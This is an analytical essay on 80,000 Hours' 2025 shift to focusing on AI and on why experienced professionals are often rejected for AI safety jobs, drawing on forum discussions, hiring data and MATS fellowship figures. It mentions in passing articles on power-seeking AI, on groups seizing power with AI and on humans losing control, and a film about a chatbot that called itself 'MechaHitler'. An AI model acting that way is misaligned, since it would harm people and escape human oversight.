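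80,000 Hours planned to judge new work by how much it would help AI go better. Work on subjects that weren't obviously about AI could qualify, such as an article on biological weapons if AI made them easier to build. Staff still had to decide whether a podcast guest on another subject would attract a large enough audience, and whether general career advice was relevant enough.

80,000 Hours acknowledged that other causes would get less attention as a result. It suggested that someone else might start a careers service for biosecurity or nuclear security, and named two existing alternatives, Animal Advocacy Careers and Probably Good. Its old articles and episodes would stay online, though it might promote them less.

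### What was new

80,000 Hours had ranked AI first on its list of the world's problems since 2016, and many of its staff already considered AI their main priority. It had restarted headhunting in 2023 and, in mid-2024, decided to set up a video programme. Chana Messinger, who joined in early 2025 to run it, wrote in the discussion of the announcement that 80,000 Hours had been talking about the change for more than a year. OpenAI's o3, announced in December 2024, therefore can't have started those conversations, although it may have strengthened the case for the change.

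Leadership changes also affected the timing. 80,000 Hours had temporary leadership for a long period after FTX collapsed, until it appointed Bowerman in January 2024. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours said that the temporary leadership had made ambitious long-term plans harder, and that it had since been stable enough to develop its strategy.

80,000 Hours' main new commitment was to stop producing most material on other causes. It did not announce a policy of preferring mid-career people. Headhunting and direct approaches favour people who can start a job soon, but that can include graduating students with the right skills. 80,000 Hours also advised other people and organisations, in any cause, to consider whether their plans matched their timelines and whether to choose work that would produce results sooner, which both students and experienced officials could do.

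Arden Koehler, who ran the website, came closest to linking the change to age. She hoped it would attract older people who hadn't responded to 80,000 Hours' earlier messages and might find urgency more motivating. But the marketing team also planned that year to reach more Chinese students in English-speaking countries.

80,000 Hours wrote for people who already had careers. Its article *How to Pivot to AI Safety Without Restarting Your Career*, by a former writer on religion and medieval history, recommends looking first for an AI safety version of one's present job. A marketer could explain AI risks to the public, and an event planner could run conferences for researchers. Experience in government can be valuable even if it had nothing to do with AI. The article also suggests that people who can't use their existing skills consider starting again, especially if they are under 30, since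 a 45-year-old would have more to lose.

### Objections and replies

Much of the criticism was about what effective altruism would lose. One commenter, Rockwell, argued that newer and smaller projects couldn't soon replace a careers service with 13 years of work, a trusted name and prominent search results. Forum members voted this comment up to 185 points, compared with 228 for the announcement.

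Rockwell also objected that an organisation that appealed only to people worried about AGI might fail to reach people who had spent their careers reducing nuclear or biological risks. If transformative AI was five years away, those people needed to be doing their best work immediately, whether or not they believed the forecast.

Cody Fenwick of 80,000 Hours replied within ten hours. He agreed that nuclear and biological work remained important, and said the new strategy covered it where it affected a world with rapidly advancing AI. He thought the loss was smaller than Rockwell feared, because the general career guide would stay online and AI had been the top priority for years. But he accepted that 80,000 Hours might lose some of its usual audience, which could even reduce its effect on AI.

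Another commenter, zdgroff, worked on AI full time but still thought a central organisation shouldn't commit to one cause. He argued that ranking existential risk above every other problem probably requires longtermism, the view that improving the prospects of future generations is among the most important things people can do. He thought it might even require letting a tiny chance of an enormous benefit outweigh much surer ways of doing good. He also cited a survey in which about 30% of people in effective altruism said they wouldn't have got involved if it hadn't focused on their top cause, which for most of them wasn't existential risk.

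Koehler answered that the risks from AGI were high enough to justify the priority without relying on tiny probabilities, though the justification might require some concern for people not yet born. She agreed that the change could shrink 80,000 Hours' audience, but thought it could still do more good overall because some careers do far more good than others.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80,000 Hours helped 40 people a year into AI work and 60 into other causes before it narrowed its focus, and 60 and 10 afterwards. With 20 more people entering AI and 50 fewer entering other causes, the change would be worthwhile if the average move into AI did more than 2.5 times as much good as the average move into another cause. If only five more people entered AI, the ratio would have to exceed 10. Critics could therefore reject the change while agreeing that AI was the most important problem.

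Rockwell wanted 80,000 Hours to keep its name for general advice and launch the AI work separately. Håkon Harnes asked whether it had considered this, since readers might be confused by old articles about many causes beside new ones about AI. Koehler said the team was still considering a second website, perhaps called "10,000 Hours", but leaned towards changing the existing one. A new site would take time to build and attract readers, and 80,000 Hours wanted to state its views on AI on its main site. It wasn't considering a separate organisation. The answer didn't satisfy those who thought general advice needed protecting.

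Harnes also worried that fewer people would join effective altruism, because many first arrive through global health or animal welfare and consider AI later. This route can lead to a career in AI safety, so the objection matters even to someone who cares only about AI. In the movement's 2024 survey, 59% of respondents said 80,000 Hours had been important in getting them involved. Messinger admitted she was worried about losing newcomers but considered the change worth it. She also thought AI had become much less abstract to the public. The Centre for Effective Altruism promised to keep promoting the movement's principles rather than a single cause, and expected to help fill some of the gaps.

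Harnes also asked whether people might distrust 80,000 Hours for years if AI progress stalled. Koehler agreed that its reputation might suffer, but said she would still feel good about having expressed its uncertain views honestly. She added that slow progress would probably be better for the world, even if it was worse for 80,000 Hours. Another commenter pointed out that 80,000 Hours would gain credibility if it turned out to be right.

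One commenter also asked 80,000 Hours to commit publicly to returning to a broader focus if investment in AI fell below a stated amount, or if models failed a chosen benchmark by 2030. 80,000 Hours does not seem to have answered directly. It had said in the announcement that it would identify signs that the strategy was going wrong, but it set no thresholds. Publishing some would have helped outsiders tell a failed forecast from one that was merely late. But good thresholds would have been hard to choose, because AI can become dangerous without passing a particular benchmark, and investment can fall for reasons unrelated to technical progress.

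Others criticised how 80,000 Hours had made the announcement. One person complained that it read as if the team had decided to go all in on AI without considering the downsides. Koehler, who had reviewed the text before publication, wished she had done more to show that the staff had considered them. In *The recent pivot by 80 000 hours to focus on AI*, BiologyTranslated objected to the lack of warning. BiologyTranslated was a young newcomer who had moved from clinical medicine towards biosecurity with the help of the site's list of problems, and who used the site to introduce people to effective altruism at a university group. Advance notice might have given Probably Good time to prepare for more users, and student groups time to find other material. One reply described the announcement as an honest statement of what had long been true, and BiologyTranslated partly accepted this.

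### New material and a larger staff

80,000 Hours soon began to change what it published. By its 2025 review, it had added an AI section to its website, including an article arguing that AGI could arrive by 2030. It had written about groups using AI to seize power, people misusing it to cause catastrophes, and humanity gradually losing control as AI takes over more human work. Its podcast still covered other subjects, and *EA organization updates July 2025* (2025) lists a recent interview about American foreign policy.

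The topics were much less varied by late 2026. 80,000 Hours' *Archive* (2026) lists 12 posts on its Substack newsletter between 24 September and 30 November, all about AI. They include proposals for the new American Congress, an account of how AI might cause human extinction, and tips for meeting AI safety people in the San Francisco Bay Area.

Job board staff began to highlight important AGI jobs and tried new ways of sorting the list. For global health, climate change and animal welfare, they relied more on outside evaluators and accepted that they might miss jobs at less established organisations. When 80,000 Hours tested alternative ranking methods at the end of 2025, its existing method performed best.

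The staff grew from about 37 in 2024, counting contractors and adjusting for part-time work, to 50 "primary staff" by early 2026, though the two figures may count staff slightly differently. Seventeen of the 50 worked on the website, podcast and videos, 12 on advising, headhunting and the job board, and 15 on operations. In May 2026, 80,000 Hours advertised eight more posts.

When a reader asked why 80,000 Hours had only 50 staff after 15 years, Koehler said it had hired slowly and set a high bar, probably to a fault. Changes of chief executive had also made hiring difficult. The growth matched the plan announced in 2025 but also reflected these earlier hiring problems.

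80,000 Hours had spent $4.8 million on social media advertisements and sponsored YouTube videos over two and a half years. In the second quarter of 2025, it concluded that these weren't attracting its most promising users cheaply enough, so it planned to cut annual marketing spending from about $3 million to about $1 million. The announced reason was cost, which would have mattered under the old strategy too, but the marketing team also started trying to attract people whose first interest was AI.

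### Audience growth and career changes

The video programme quickly reached more people than anything else 80,000 Hours made. Its channel, AI in Context, launched on 9 July 2025 with a 34-minute film about *AI 2027*, the scenario Kokotajlo co-wrote. The film had nearly two million views in a week and over ten million by May 2026. A second film, about a chatbot that had called itself "MechaHitler", passed three million views.

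80,000 Hours measures its audience partly in engagement hours, the time people spend with its material. The total rose from about 446,000 hours in 2022 to 579,000 in 2024. By the time of its review in 2025, that year's total was already more than twice the 2024 total, mainly because of video. The first film had 5.1 million views by then. If people watched it for ten minutes on average, those views would come to 850,000 hours, more than the 2024 total for all of 80,000 Hours' material.

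This is strong evidence that many people will watch a good film about AI, but weak evidence that they will change careers. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum calculated that 80,000 Hours spent $14.90 per engagement hour in 2022 and $18.00 in 2024. The new videos probably reduced that cost a great deal in 2025, but they would have done so even if no viewer ever applied for a job.

By contrast, newsletter subscriptions grew more slowly in late 2025 and website visits fell, which 80,000 Hours attributed mainly to the marketing cuts. The narrower subject may also have put some readers off, as critics had predicted. 80,000 Hours made both changes in the same year, so its totals don't show the effect of each one separately.

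Job placements are closer to what 80,000 Hours wants to achieve. It knew of 142 people who had found jobs or other opportunities through its job board in 2024, and 40 in 2025 by the time of its review. A later survey of 91 organisations found about 181 more placements. At the 45 organisations that gave usable answers, applicants from the board made up about 21% of the top candidates, though the number of weaker applicants had also risen since 2024.

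The survey shows that employers found the board useful, but not whether the new strategy made it more useful, because 80,000 Hours didn't say how many of the 181 people had found their positions after March 2025. The organization also counted fellowships and volunteer work, and its board listed jobs in other causes.

80,000 Hours says on its *About* page that it has supported more than 1,000 people in changing careers to work on risks from AI. It gives no dates, and the figure includes people supported through its research and other resources as well as those it helped directly. Because 80,000 Hours has ranked AI as its top problem for about a decade, many of these people may have moved long before the announcement. A comparison of AI career changes in 2024 and 2026, broken down by experience, would be much more informative.

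### The 2026 career guide

80,000 Hours also published a book that didn't entirely fit its new focus. It had agreed in 2024 to publish its career guide with Penguin Random House, and it went ahead after the announcement because the text was nearly ready and would reach new readers. *80,000 Hours*, by Benjamin Todd, came out on 26 May 2026 in the United States and two days later in Britain. Publishers Weekly describes it as an update to the guide he self-published in 2016.

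Todd spent most of a year revising the book and added two chapters on AI, one on the job market and one on why he considers AI the most pressing problem. 80,000 Hours still called it a "cause-agnostic introduction" to choosing a career, with advice on satisfying work, building skills and making a plan. The book therefore kept some of the general career advice that critics had wanted 80,000 Hours to keep offering.

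The earlier edition had found about 60,000 readers, and Penguin hoped the new one would reach 200,000 within two years. Penguin advertises the book as a *Sunday Times* bestseller. Staff at 80,000 Hours believe the guide has already led hundreds, perhaps thousands, of people to change their career plans. Even if they are right, that doesn't show how many readers of the new edition will do so, or how many will choose to work on AI.

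The book suited people at the start of their careers. The 80,000 hours in its title represent 40 years of work, whereas a 45-year-old who retires at 65 has about 40,000 hours left. Hindustan Times' *Why traditional career advice is failing Gen Z* (2026) reviewed it with two other books for people leaving college and judged it the most original and helpful of the three. The reviewer mainly complained that trying to do the most good implies only one career is ever right, and that this standard could drive a reader mad.

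### The strategy in 2026

The four goals were for 2025 only, and 80,000 Hours had said it would revisit its priorities afterwards. Its May 2026 strategy document kept the focus on AI and defined it more specifically as threats to humanity's future from power-seeking AI systems, small groups that use AI to gain extreme control, and biological dangers that AI makes worse.

In the document, 80,000 Hours wrote that AI would be able to do most economically valuable mental work "likely by 2040", and possibly much sooner. It explained that it had chosen a cautious date to keep the document from becoming outdated quickly, so 2040 shouldn't be read as a later forecast than AGI by 2030. 80,000 Hours also said it would change its strategy if it stopped believing that AI was the most pressing problem, a condition that outsiders can't check as easily as an investment figure or a test result.

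By September 2026, 80,000 Hours had published little evaluation of the change. In its 2025 review, it reported that staff seemed more energetic and that teams had changed their priorities. It also warned that the review was more positive than it would otherwise have been, because it was short and problems are harder to explain briefly. The latest update listed in its *Organisational reviews* covered the second half of 2025 and gave staffing and programme news without assessing whether the new strategy had worked.

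In March 2025, 80,000 Hours said that not everyone who wanted to do the most good should work on AI. Todd, interviewed on its podcast when the book came out, still explained why not everyone needed to bet on the shortest timeline, according to the show notes on Brapodd. The tone became more urgent six months later. On 30 November 2026, the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez asked listeners who could work on AI safety to make a plan that week and apply for several jobs before Christmas. In *It's still up to us in 2027*, she also asked people working on other important problems to stop that work. She said she used to hedge when asked about such a move, but no longer would.

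Rodriguez's appeal suited people with experience. One of her examples was Anca Florescu, who had spent about 15 years running operations at an education company. Rodriguez thought AI companies might pass a point of no return within 12 to 18 months, which would leave no time for a degree. She didn't exclude students, but a first-year undergraduate would have to leave university or work while studying to do what she asked.

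Rodriguez borrowed a calculation from Claire Zabel, who by then led Coefficient Giving's work on short timelines. If only a year is left, someone who needs three months to switch has nine useful months, so by waiting one more month she loses a ninth of them, or 11%. With five years left, she would have 57 useful months and would lose less than 2% of them by waiting a month.

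## Why experienced applicants were often rejected

By the time Rodriguez made her appeal, many experienced people had already applied for AI safety jobs without success. In *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles (FBB #5)*, the field-builder gergo (2025) described what dozens of them had told him at effective altruism conferences. They took an introductory course, decided to change career and applied for very competitive jobs. Employers turned them down early, even for jobs below their level of experience, and didn't explain why.

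Gergő Gáspár was executive director of the European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS), which coordinates courses and helps people start local groups, until he left to run EA UK, according to *ENAIS is looking for an Executive Director (apply by 20th October)* (gergo and ENAIS, 2025). He thought many of these applicants had the right skills but lacked context. One of them had applied to be chief of staff at Open Philanthropy and failed at the first stage, then told him "Oh, I get it now" after going to a conference.

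### Skill and context

In gergo's account, context includes knowing what the main organisations do and how they expect to reduce risk. It also includes having volunteered, met people and read certain books, and knowing terms such as "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. He added some history, including the collapse of FTX and why many people in AI safety want to keep their distance from effective altruism. One reader thought his list was too long, and he agreed to remove a name.

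He drew a chart with skill on the vertical axis and context on the horizontal. A senior operations manager who has run the finances, contracts and hiring of a 200-person company, but took her first AI safety course last month, would be near the top left. A graduate who spent three years in a university AI safety group, has read most of the books and knows people at several organisations would be near the bottom right. The best-placed applicants have plenty of both and are at the top right. But jobs differ in how much of each they require, and he thought context mattered much less for some than for others.

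| Context matters less | Context matters more |
|---|---|
| Experimental technical research, such as mechanistic interpretability | Theoretical technical research |
| Specialisms such as information security and policies on computer chips | Broad policy and strategy research |
| Marketing and communications | Fundraising from funders within the field |
| Operations | Field-building |
| – | Middle and upper management |

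The senior operations manager fits both columns, because she works in operations and would expect to join the upper management. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* distinguishes "hard" operations, such as finance and law, from "soft" operations, such as managing programmes or staff development. Organisations can typically hire outsiders for hard operations. For soft operations they usually want someone who knows the field, and small organisations want that for almost every operations job. The manager's best chance is therefore probably a finance post at a larger organisation, even if she could run all of its operations.

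People also disagreed about how quickly experienced professionals could catch up. In his post, gergo said that newcomers could gain context fairly quickly. Tom Rowlands, who worked at Open Philanthropy but was giving his own view, replied that it could take much longer for senior jobs. Someone from quantitative finance might have excellent skills for grantmaking, but would still need to learn the strengths and weaknesses of different plans for reducing risk and which other funders might pay for them, which is more than a five-day course can teach.

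Another reader, Peter Drotos, worked in hardware. He had found that his lack of context was mainly a problem when he tried to gain it, because advisers at 80,000 Hours and the organisers of EAGx, a series of effective altruism conferences, expected him to have some already.

### Jobs that nobody advertised

An operations manager may never hear of a job that suits her. gergo said he wouldn't be surprised if 30 to 50% of paid roles in the movement were filled outside open hiring rounds. Some employers ask their contacts for names and consider only those people. Others hire a volunteer or someone who has done a small contract well. Some people create their own jobs by raising money for a project.

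Open hiring rounds take up staff time, since they often involve several interviews, timed tests and a trial lasting a day or even a week. One organisation flew in its two finalists to work beside the staff for a week. Managers also fear having to dismiss someone, partly because funders may take a dismissal as a sign of bad management. Because the field is small, they think they already know most of the people who could do the job.

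Conor Barnes, commenting on the post, had the same impression but thought the share depended heavily on seniority. He estimated that employers made more than 80% of senior hires without a public advertisement, compared with about 20% of junior ones. Both men were giving impressions and had not counted hires. Their estimates are compatible, since Barnes's figures would give an overall share of 30 to 50% if between a sixth and a half of all hires were senior. If Barnes is right, the operations manager can find at most two in ten suitably senior jobs on a job board, compared with about eight in ten junior jobs for a graduate.

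An outsider whom no hiring manager knows has little chance of getting an unadvertised job, and some of those jobs were only ever open to the person who raised the money. Relying on advertisements therefore doesn't necessarily halve her chances, contrary to gergo's suggestion. She might do better by meeting people or getting into a headhunter's database. BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, an event page for people who want to enter the field, likewise calls the route in "largely informal". Generalists in this field work in operations, communications, management and similar jobs rather than in research or policy.

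### Age and politics

Geoffrey Miller, another reader of gergo's post, thought it overlooked two kinds of prejudice. He had often met young people in effective altruism who assumed that older people were closed-minded, unable to learn and hard to work with. He also thought applicants had to show left-leaning politics, atheism and a globalist outlook, none of which is necessarily connected to AI safety.

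Patrick Gruban, who had just turned 50 and worked for the advisory service Successif, said this account of age didn't match his experience. He had needed to learn the subject and how younger colleagues communicated, but that seemed to him much like any change of field. He found people open to his ideas if he was open to theirs. He agreed that effective altruism leaned left, though he thought AI safety nonprofits did so less than other nonprofits. It took him some time to realise that he could be the only person in the room with a different view and still be welcome. But he warned that organisations unaware of their own biases sometimes hire people much like their founders, or fail to integrate experienced staff.

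Miller and Gruban were both generalising from personal experience, and Gruban had already found a job in the field. The original post offers some support for Miller's view. In it, gergo predicted that for senior jobs requiring a lot of context, hiring managers would choose a less experienced insider over an older professional who might argue about which AI risks mattered most, because they would expect the older person's mind to be harder to change. He thought older people probably were harder to persuade on average, though a particular applicant might not be. An employer who rejects a 50-year-old for that reason is judging her by her age, regardless of how much she knows about AI.

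The subject came up again in June 2026, when readers discussed *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026), a web designer's account of trying to enter the field. Ben West, who was trying to hire generalists, wanted a way to advertise for highly skilled ones. He worried that putting "senior" in a job title would deter talented young people and attract "untalented old people". Brittany Miller asked why he was reluctant to hire older people. She had recently attended a BlueDot session where many questioners were convinced they had experienced ageism, though she didn't claim they were right. West answered that he had no such reluctance and had over 20 years' experience himself. He wanted a word that meant skill without implying age.

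This exchange helps explain why older applicants suspect age discrimination, though it doesn't show that West or anyone else rejected a candidate because of age. Employers rarely tell applicants why they were rejected, so a 50-year-old can't know whether the reason was her age, her lack of context or a better candidate. An employer could test for age bias by removing dates of birth and graduation from applications and checking whether older applicants then did better.

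### Knowing the arguments and agreeing with them

David Kristoffersson, a hiring manager at a small AI safety and governance group, thought such groups had hired too many insiders, and he tried to look more widely. He told gergo that he didn't care whether applicants knew the field's jargon, people or events. For example, they needed to understand the idea that AI might develop very fast, but not to know the phrase "takeoff speed". He warned applicants that other employers might be stricter.

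He did, however, want people to agree with certain foundations. They had to care about having an impact, and to have thought seriously about AI risk and fairly short timelines. An engineer who read everything on the list and concluded that AGI was probably 40 years away could still fail that test. Employers who expect AGI soon have some reason to use this test, since colleagues who disagree about the date may also disagree about which projects to start. But belief in short timelines, which led organisations to look for experienced people, can also lead them to reject some of them.

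DW11, a commenter on Marais's account, distinguished two requirements, context and alignment. Context is knowledge that helps someone do a job. Alignment here means actually believing in the mission, not alignment research. Someone who has spent years in the community is less likely to leave for a better-paid job, so an employer may value those years even if the work requires little specialist knowledge. DW11 thought employers demanded far too much proof of alignment from generalists, because a web designer or personnel manager who moved to an ordinary AI company would do little to make AI more dangerous.

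The chart's horizontal axis largely combines these requirements, even though some are harder for the operations manager to meet than others. She can learn within a few weeks which organisations do what, but she can't simply decide to believe that AI may threaten humanity's survival, and gergo advised applicants not to fake that belief.

### Vague advertisements and weak applications

In May 2026, Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving appealed for people to join the organization (lukeprog, 2026, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*). He wrote that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that Coefficient Giving had extended its deadline because too few people had applied. Weeks later, an unsuccessful applicant posted what they said was the rejection email, which gave the number of applications as over 1,500. The email covered jobs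 in biosecurity as well as AI, and many people may have applied after the extension, but applicants were still understandably annoyed.

The blogger Scott Alexander had already objected to this kind of appeal. He wrote that organisations said they desperately needed people, then told the thousands of clever people who had put in a lot of effort that the appeal wasn't meant for them. He no longer urged friends who seemed suitable to apply. In reply, lukeprog said that some senior or specialist posts required several years' experience, while many generalist posts suited new graduates. Coefficient Giving often hired fewer people than planned in a round because it wouldn't lower its hiring standards. One reason it kept to them was that managers had little time to supervise new staff.

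According to the rejection email, the strongest applicants had meaningful previous exposure to AI safety, biosecurity or a related field, proposed good projects, and reasoned well under uncertainty in a short assignment. With the first criterion, the employer confirmed part of the context argument. But the other two mainly test judgement, so a lack of context can't explain every rejection.

Some employers struggled to describe what they wanted. West considered writing "if you can do X, then you should apply", but feared this would mostly test people's confidence. Asking for people who had already done X would exclude anyone whose experience was slightly different. Asking trusted contacts for names would work well, but it would mean never hiring outside his circle. Mark Aiken, another of Marais's readers, blamed vague job descriptions. He had seen "chief of staff" used for both strategic jobs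 and administrative assistant jobs. If an advertisement asked for a personnel manager to help a growing organisation recruit, he might apply. If it mentioned setting pay and following employment law in several countries, he would know he lacked the expertise and save everyone's time by not applying.

Applicants can also give employers too little evidence of their ability. Marais had repeatedly heard that she should write about AI safety in public, but doubted this was a good use of most people's time. West shared her doubts. He thought applicants should show that they had succeeded at the kind of work they wanted to do, which usually isn't writing, but admitted that generalists find this hard. An operations manager, for example, can't publish her old employer's contracts and personnel files the way a programmer can publish code.

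BlueDot often rejects promising people because of a poor application, gergo noted, and many of them get onto a course at the third attempt. He didn't know whether they had learned more about the field by then or just tried harder, and the two are hard to tell apart from outside.

### Six months without a contract

Marais became worried about AI in late 2025 after watching 80,000 Hours' film about *AI 2027*. She took an introductory course in effective altruism, had two careers advice calls and began volunteering. She interviewed users for AISafety.com and led the redesign of its events page. She also designed and built a new website for a second organisation and set up a database of signatures for it. She then took BlueDot's short course and went to a conference in London, where people again told her that the field needed her skills.

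After six months Marais had promising leads but no paid contract. She had supported herself with commercial projects while treating them "like a side project", which is easier for a freelancer than for an operations manager with a full-time job. She also worried that organisations might exploit people who cared about the cause, felt they ought to make sacrifices, and needed to work unpaid before anyone would pay them.

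Others had spent longer. Drotos, the hardware specialist, had put 5 to 15 hours a week into his career change for two years, equivalent to 13 to 39 weeks of full-time work. He was still waiting for an offer that met his own standard. Leonie W, who replied to Marais, had been unemployed for 15 months and had spent more than six of them looking for an operations job in AI safety or other high-impact work.

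Karen Maria Alston had watched talented professionals study, volunteer and make contacts for months, then give up and take jobs elsewhere. One of her career mentors was leaving the field because she had a family and needed an income. Alston asked whether the system was selecting people who could afford a long period of uncertainty over those who could contribute most. Marais thought this might be partly appropriate, since jobs that depend on a few donors are themselves insecure. That insecurity is a reason to want staff who can cope with losing a job, but a poor reason to make applicants work unpaid first.

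People who find a job quickly have little reason to write about it on a forum, so these accounts can't establish how long a typical career change takes. They still show that the six months of preparation assumed for the engineer in the earlier comparison with a student could be optimistic for a generalist. If she needs 18 months and AI arrives in four years, she has 2.5 useful years instead of 3.5.

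The rejections also raise the question of whether the field really lacks generalists. DW11 argued that if demand were huge, people wouldn't need to do months of free work to get a job. Cathy Bogaart, who had over 20 years' experience in communications and had worked for AI safety organisations, had seen no sign of the shortage people described. She said that if organisations had already found better people, she was happy for them. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* gives a partial, admittedly anecdotal explanation that many generalist jobs attract hundreds of applicants, but almost none meet the employer's expectations. If so, appeals for more applicants will mostly produce more rejections unless employers lower those expectations or help people meet them.

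### An aligned junior or an experienced outsider

Employers hiring for senior operations jobs usually want someone who is both experienced and committed to the mission. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, they mostly have to choose "well-aligned juniors or unaligned seniors", like the graduate or the operations manager in the earlier example.

An unnamed grantmaker in AI governance gave the review three reasons for choosing the junior candidate. First, the few people with both qualities usually do so much good in their current jobs that moving them into grantmaking might be a loss. Second, grantmaking requires an unusual combination of traits, and some of the most important, such as initiative and commitment to the mission, don't come from experience. The grantmaker thought it was usually better to hire a young person with those traits and give them time to learn, because experienced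 outsiders didn't always succeed. Third, people learn less from years of political advocacy than others expect, because advocates rarely find out which of their actions worked.

The second reason is the strongest, especially for a job where one person's judgement directs millions of dollars. The third is weaker. If feedback on policy work is so poor that veterans learn little from it, a young grantmaker won't learn much from it either. And veterans can learn some things, such as how to get a proposal through Washington, without measuring their final impact. The grantmaker had also entered the profession early, so they were defending a path that had worked for them.

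Coefficient Giving's record provides some evidence for the grantmaker's view. lukeprog named four colleagues, including Hazell, whom Coefficient Giving had hired during or soon after their studies. He said that within 18 months all four had directed a lot of money and contributed to their team's strategy. One reader pointed out that they had all gone to Harvard or Oxford. lukeprog had also picked four successes, and he didn't compare them with experienced outsiders in the same job.

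As lukeprog acknowledged, his organisation can hire only so many people at the start of their careers before it needs more experienced managers to supervise them. Hazell agreed that senior people were much harder to find, partly for this reason. Each employer may therefore be right to choose the junior candidate for a particular vacancy, even while the field runs short of managers.

The choice also depends on who can learn what they lack sooner. If the operations manager needs three months to learn the field and the graduate needs three years to learn to run a department, an employer with short timelines should prefer the manager, provided she accepts the mission. But if the job depends on years of knowledge about particular grants and organisations, what the graduate already knows may be more valuable than the manager's experience.

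### Short contracts, partners and shared lists

Aiken proposed that organisations turn more generalist work into short projects. They could hire a communications specialist to write a strategy, a personnel specialist to improve recruitment or a lawyer to review standard contracts. The organisation would get useful work, and both sides would learn whether they wanted to continue. Another of Marais's readers, Denis, suggested hiring someone reasonably good for a three-month trial instead of spending three months on recruitment.

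Trials help outsiders most because they reduce the harm done by a bad hire. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful senior hire is worth 10 points to an employer, a successful junior is worth 6, and a bad hire of either kind loses the employer 5. A junior with a 90% chance of working out has an expected value of 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 5 = 4.9 points. A senior outsider is the better choice only if her chance of working out is above 66%. If a trial reduces the loss from either kind of bad hire to 1 point, that threshold falls to about 57%.

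The trial also moves some of the risk from the employer to the worker. A freelancer like Marais might welcome a three-month contract, but the operations manager would have to resign from a permanent job to take one. A project small enough for evenings or a week's leave would suit her better. LeahC, replying to gergo, described an arrangement that avoids this problem. She connects lobbyists with 20 to 40 years' experience to organisations that need help on a policy. The lobbyists do the work without having to join the community, and can then move on.

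Short contracts work best when the employer can define the task. Alexander has sometimes worked as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which hires people who know the community to assess applications for a month or two. But lukeprog said most of his team's new capacity would go into developing strategy, identifying missing projects and finding founders for them, work that usually takes far more time and context than assessing applications.

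Experienced newcomers can also make up for missing context by working with an insider. gergo wanted them to join young people who knew the field but lacked the track record to raise money for ambitious projects. He said the closest existing programme was Agile for Good, which connects younger people in effective altruism and AI safety with experienced consultants. Together, the operations manager and the graduate would have the skill and context of someone at the top right of his chart. This could work well for a new organisation, which needs several people anyway, but it helps less when an employer can hire only one person. He didn't report how many such partnerships had succeeded.

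The third proposal is to share lists of strong candidates who were narrowly rejected. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests that organisations exchange applications or keep a common database, and that programmes invite these candidates from one another's lists straight to the second stage. It mainly discusses fellowships, but employers could do the same. Many application forms already ask for permission to pass on a candidate's details. A commenter in *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?* described a simpler method, which was to take 10 to 15 names from High Impact Professionals' directory, interview a handful and make an offer. The commenter thought most jobs didn't justify a longer search.

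A shared list would be cheap and would spare good applicants from repeating the same tests. But a list of applicants who were nearly hired would leave out anyone rejected in the first round for lack of context. Employers could fix this by recording why they turned people down. A finance director rejected as head of operations at a small research group because she didn't know the field might be the person a larger organisation needs to run its accounts.

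## Who was entering the field by 2026

Employers who rejected experienced outsiders had many younger applicants to choose from. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, the review from spring 2026, estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish research fellowships that year. 80,000 Hours had estimated that over a thousand people were working full time on risks from advanced AI in 2025. If both figures are roughly right, the fellowships may have trained more people in 2026 than the field employed in 2025.

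The fellowship estimate comes from the reviewer's own research, which was still unpublished. For the rest, the reviewer drew on published posts and documents, five interviews with senior operations professionals and conversations with others in the field. The reviewer had been in AI safety for only four months, so they asked more experienced people for comments, including Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of the research fellowship MATS. Most of the review also relies heavily on what Kidd and MATS have published, so it can't provide much independent support for MATS's claims.

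There are fewer fellows than completed fellowships because some people do more than one. *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 former fellows, found that 21.5% had done so. If each of those had done exactly two, 2,000 to 2,500 completed fellowships would represent about 1,650 to 2,050 people. Some fellows are also not new to the field. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* includes a researcher with a doctorate in alignment who had already been through MATS and another fellowship.

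The review also reports that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Pivotal, a research fellowship in London, puts its own acceptance rate at about 3% and those of similar programmes at 1 to 5%. But people apply to several at once. Someone with an independent 3% chance at each of ten fellowships would have a 26% chance of getting at least one place. In practice the chances aren't independent, since programmes look for similar qualities, and a few strong candidates probably receive several offers each.

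Many fellowships take fewer people than they have room for. In the summer of 2023, one MATS mentor accepted nobody because no application was good enough.

### MATS fellows in 2023 and 2026

MATS has published some of the most useful figures for comparing entrants over time. Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023) reported the degrees held by the summer 2023 cohort, and MATS reported those of the following winter's cohort. Kidd described a more recent mix of entrants in a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*.

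| | Summer 2023 | Winter 2023–24 | Kidd, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have a doctorate | 13% | 10% | About 15% |
| Studying for a doctorate | 10% | 18% | – |
| No bachelor's degree | 12% | – | 20% |
| Students of any kind | 30% | 48% | – |
| Median age | – | – | 27 |
| Applicants accepted | 15% | 15% | 4–5% |

The share with doctorates hardly changed, since the difference between 13% and 10% is only two people in a cohort of about 60. The share without a bachelor's degree rose from 12% to 20%, whereas a move towards experienced people would have lowered it. However, Kidd gave round numbers and didn't say exactly which cohorts they covered. The jump in students between the two 2023 cohorts came partly from doctoral students, who already have some research experience.

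After both cohorts, MATS said it wanted to reach more experienced researchers and engineers. Degrees can't show whether it succeeded with engineers, because a software engineer with 20 years of experience may have the same bachelor's degree as a new graduate. Age is a better guide. The median fellow is 27, about five years past the usual age for a first degree, which is long enough for a doctorate or a first job or two. Kidd recalled that the oldest fellow in a recent cohort was between 55 and 60. The earlier reports classified people by degree, so they can't be used to compare ages or years of work.

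A comparison with the years before 2023 isn't possible. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of these, 40% had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, 40% a master's and 20% a doctorate. But the fourth programme ran in summer 2023, some respondents may have finished degrees after leaving MATS, and the alumni who didn't reply may have had different qualifications.

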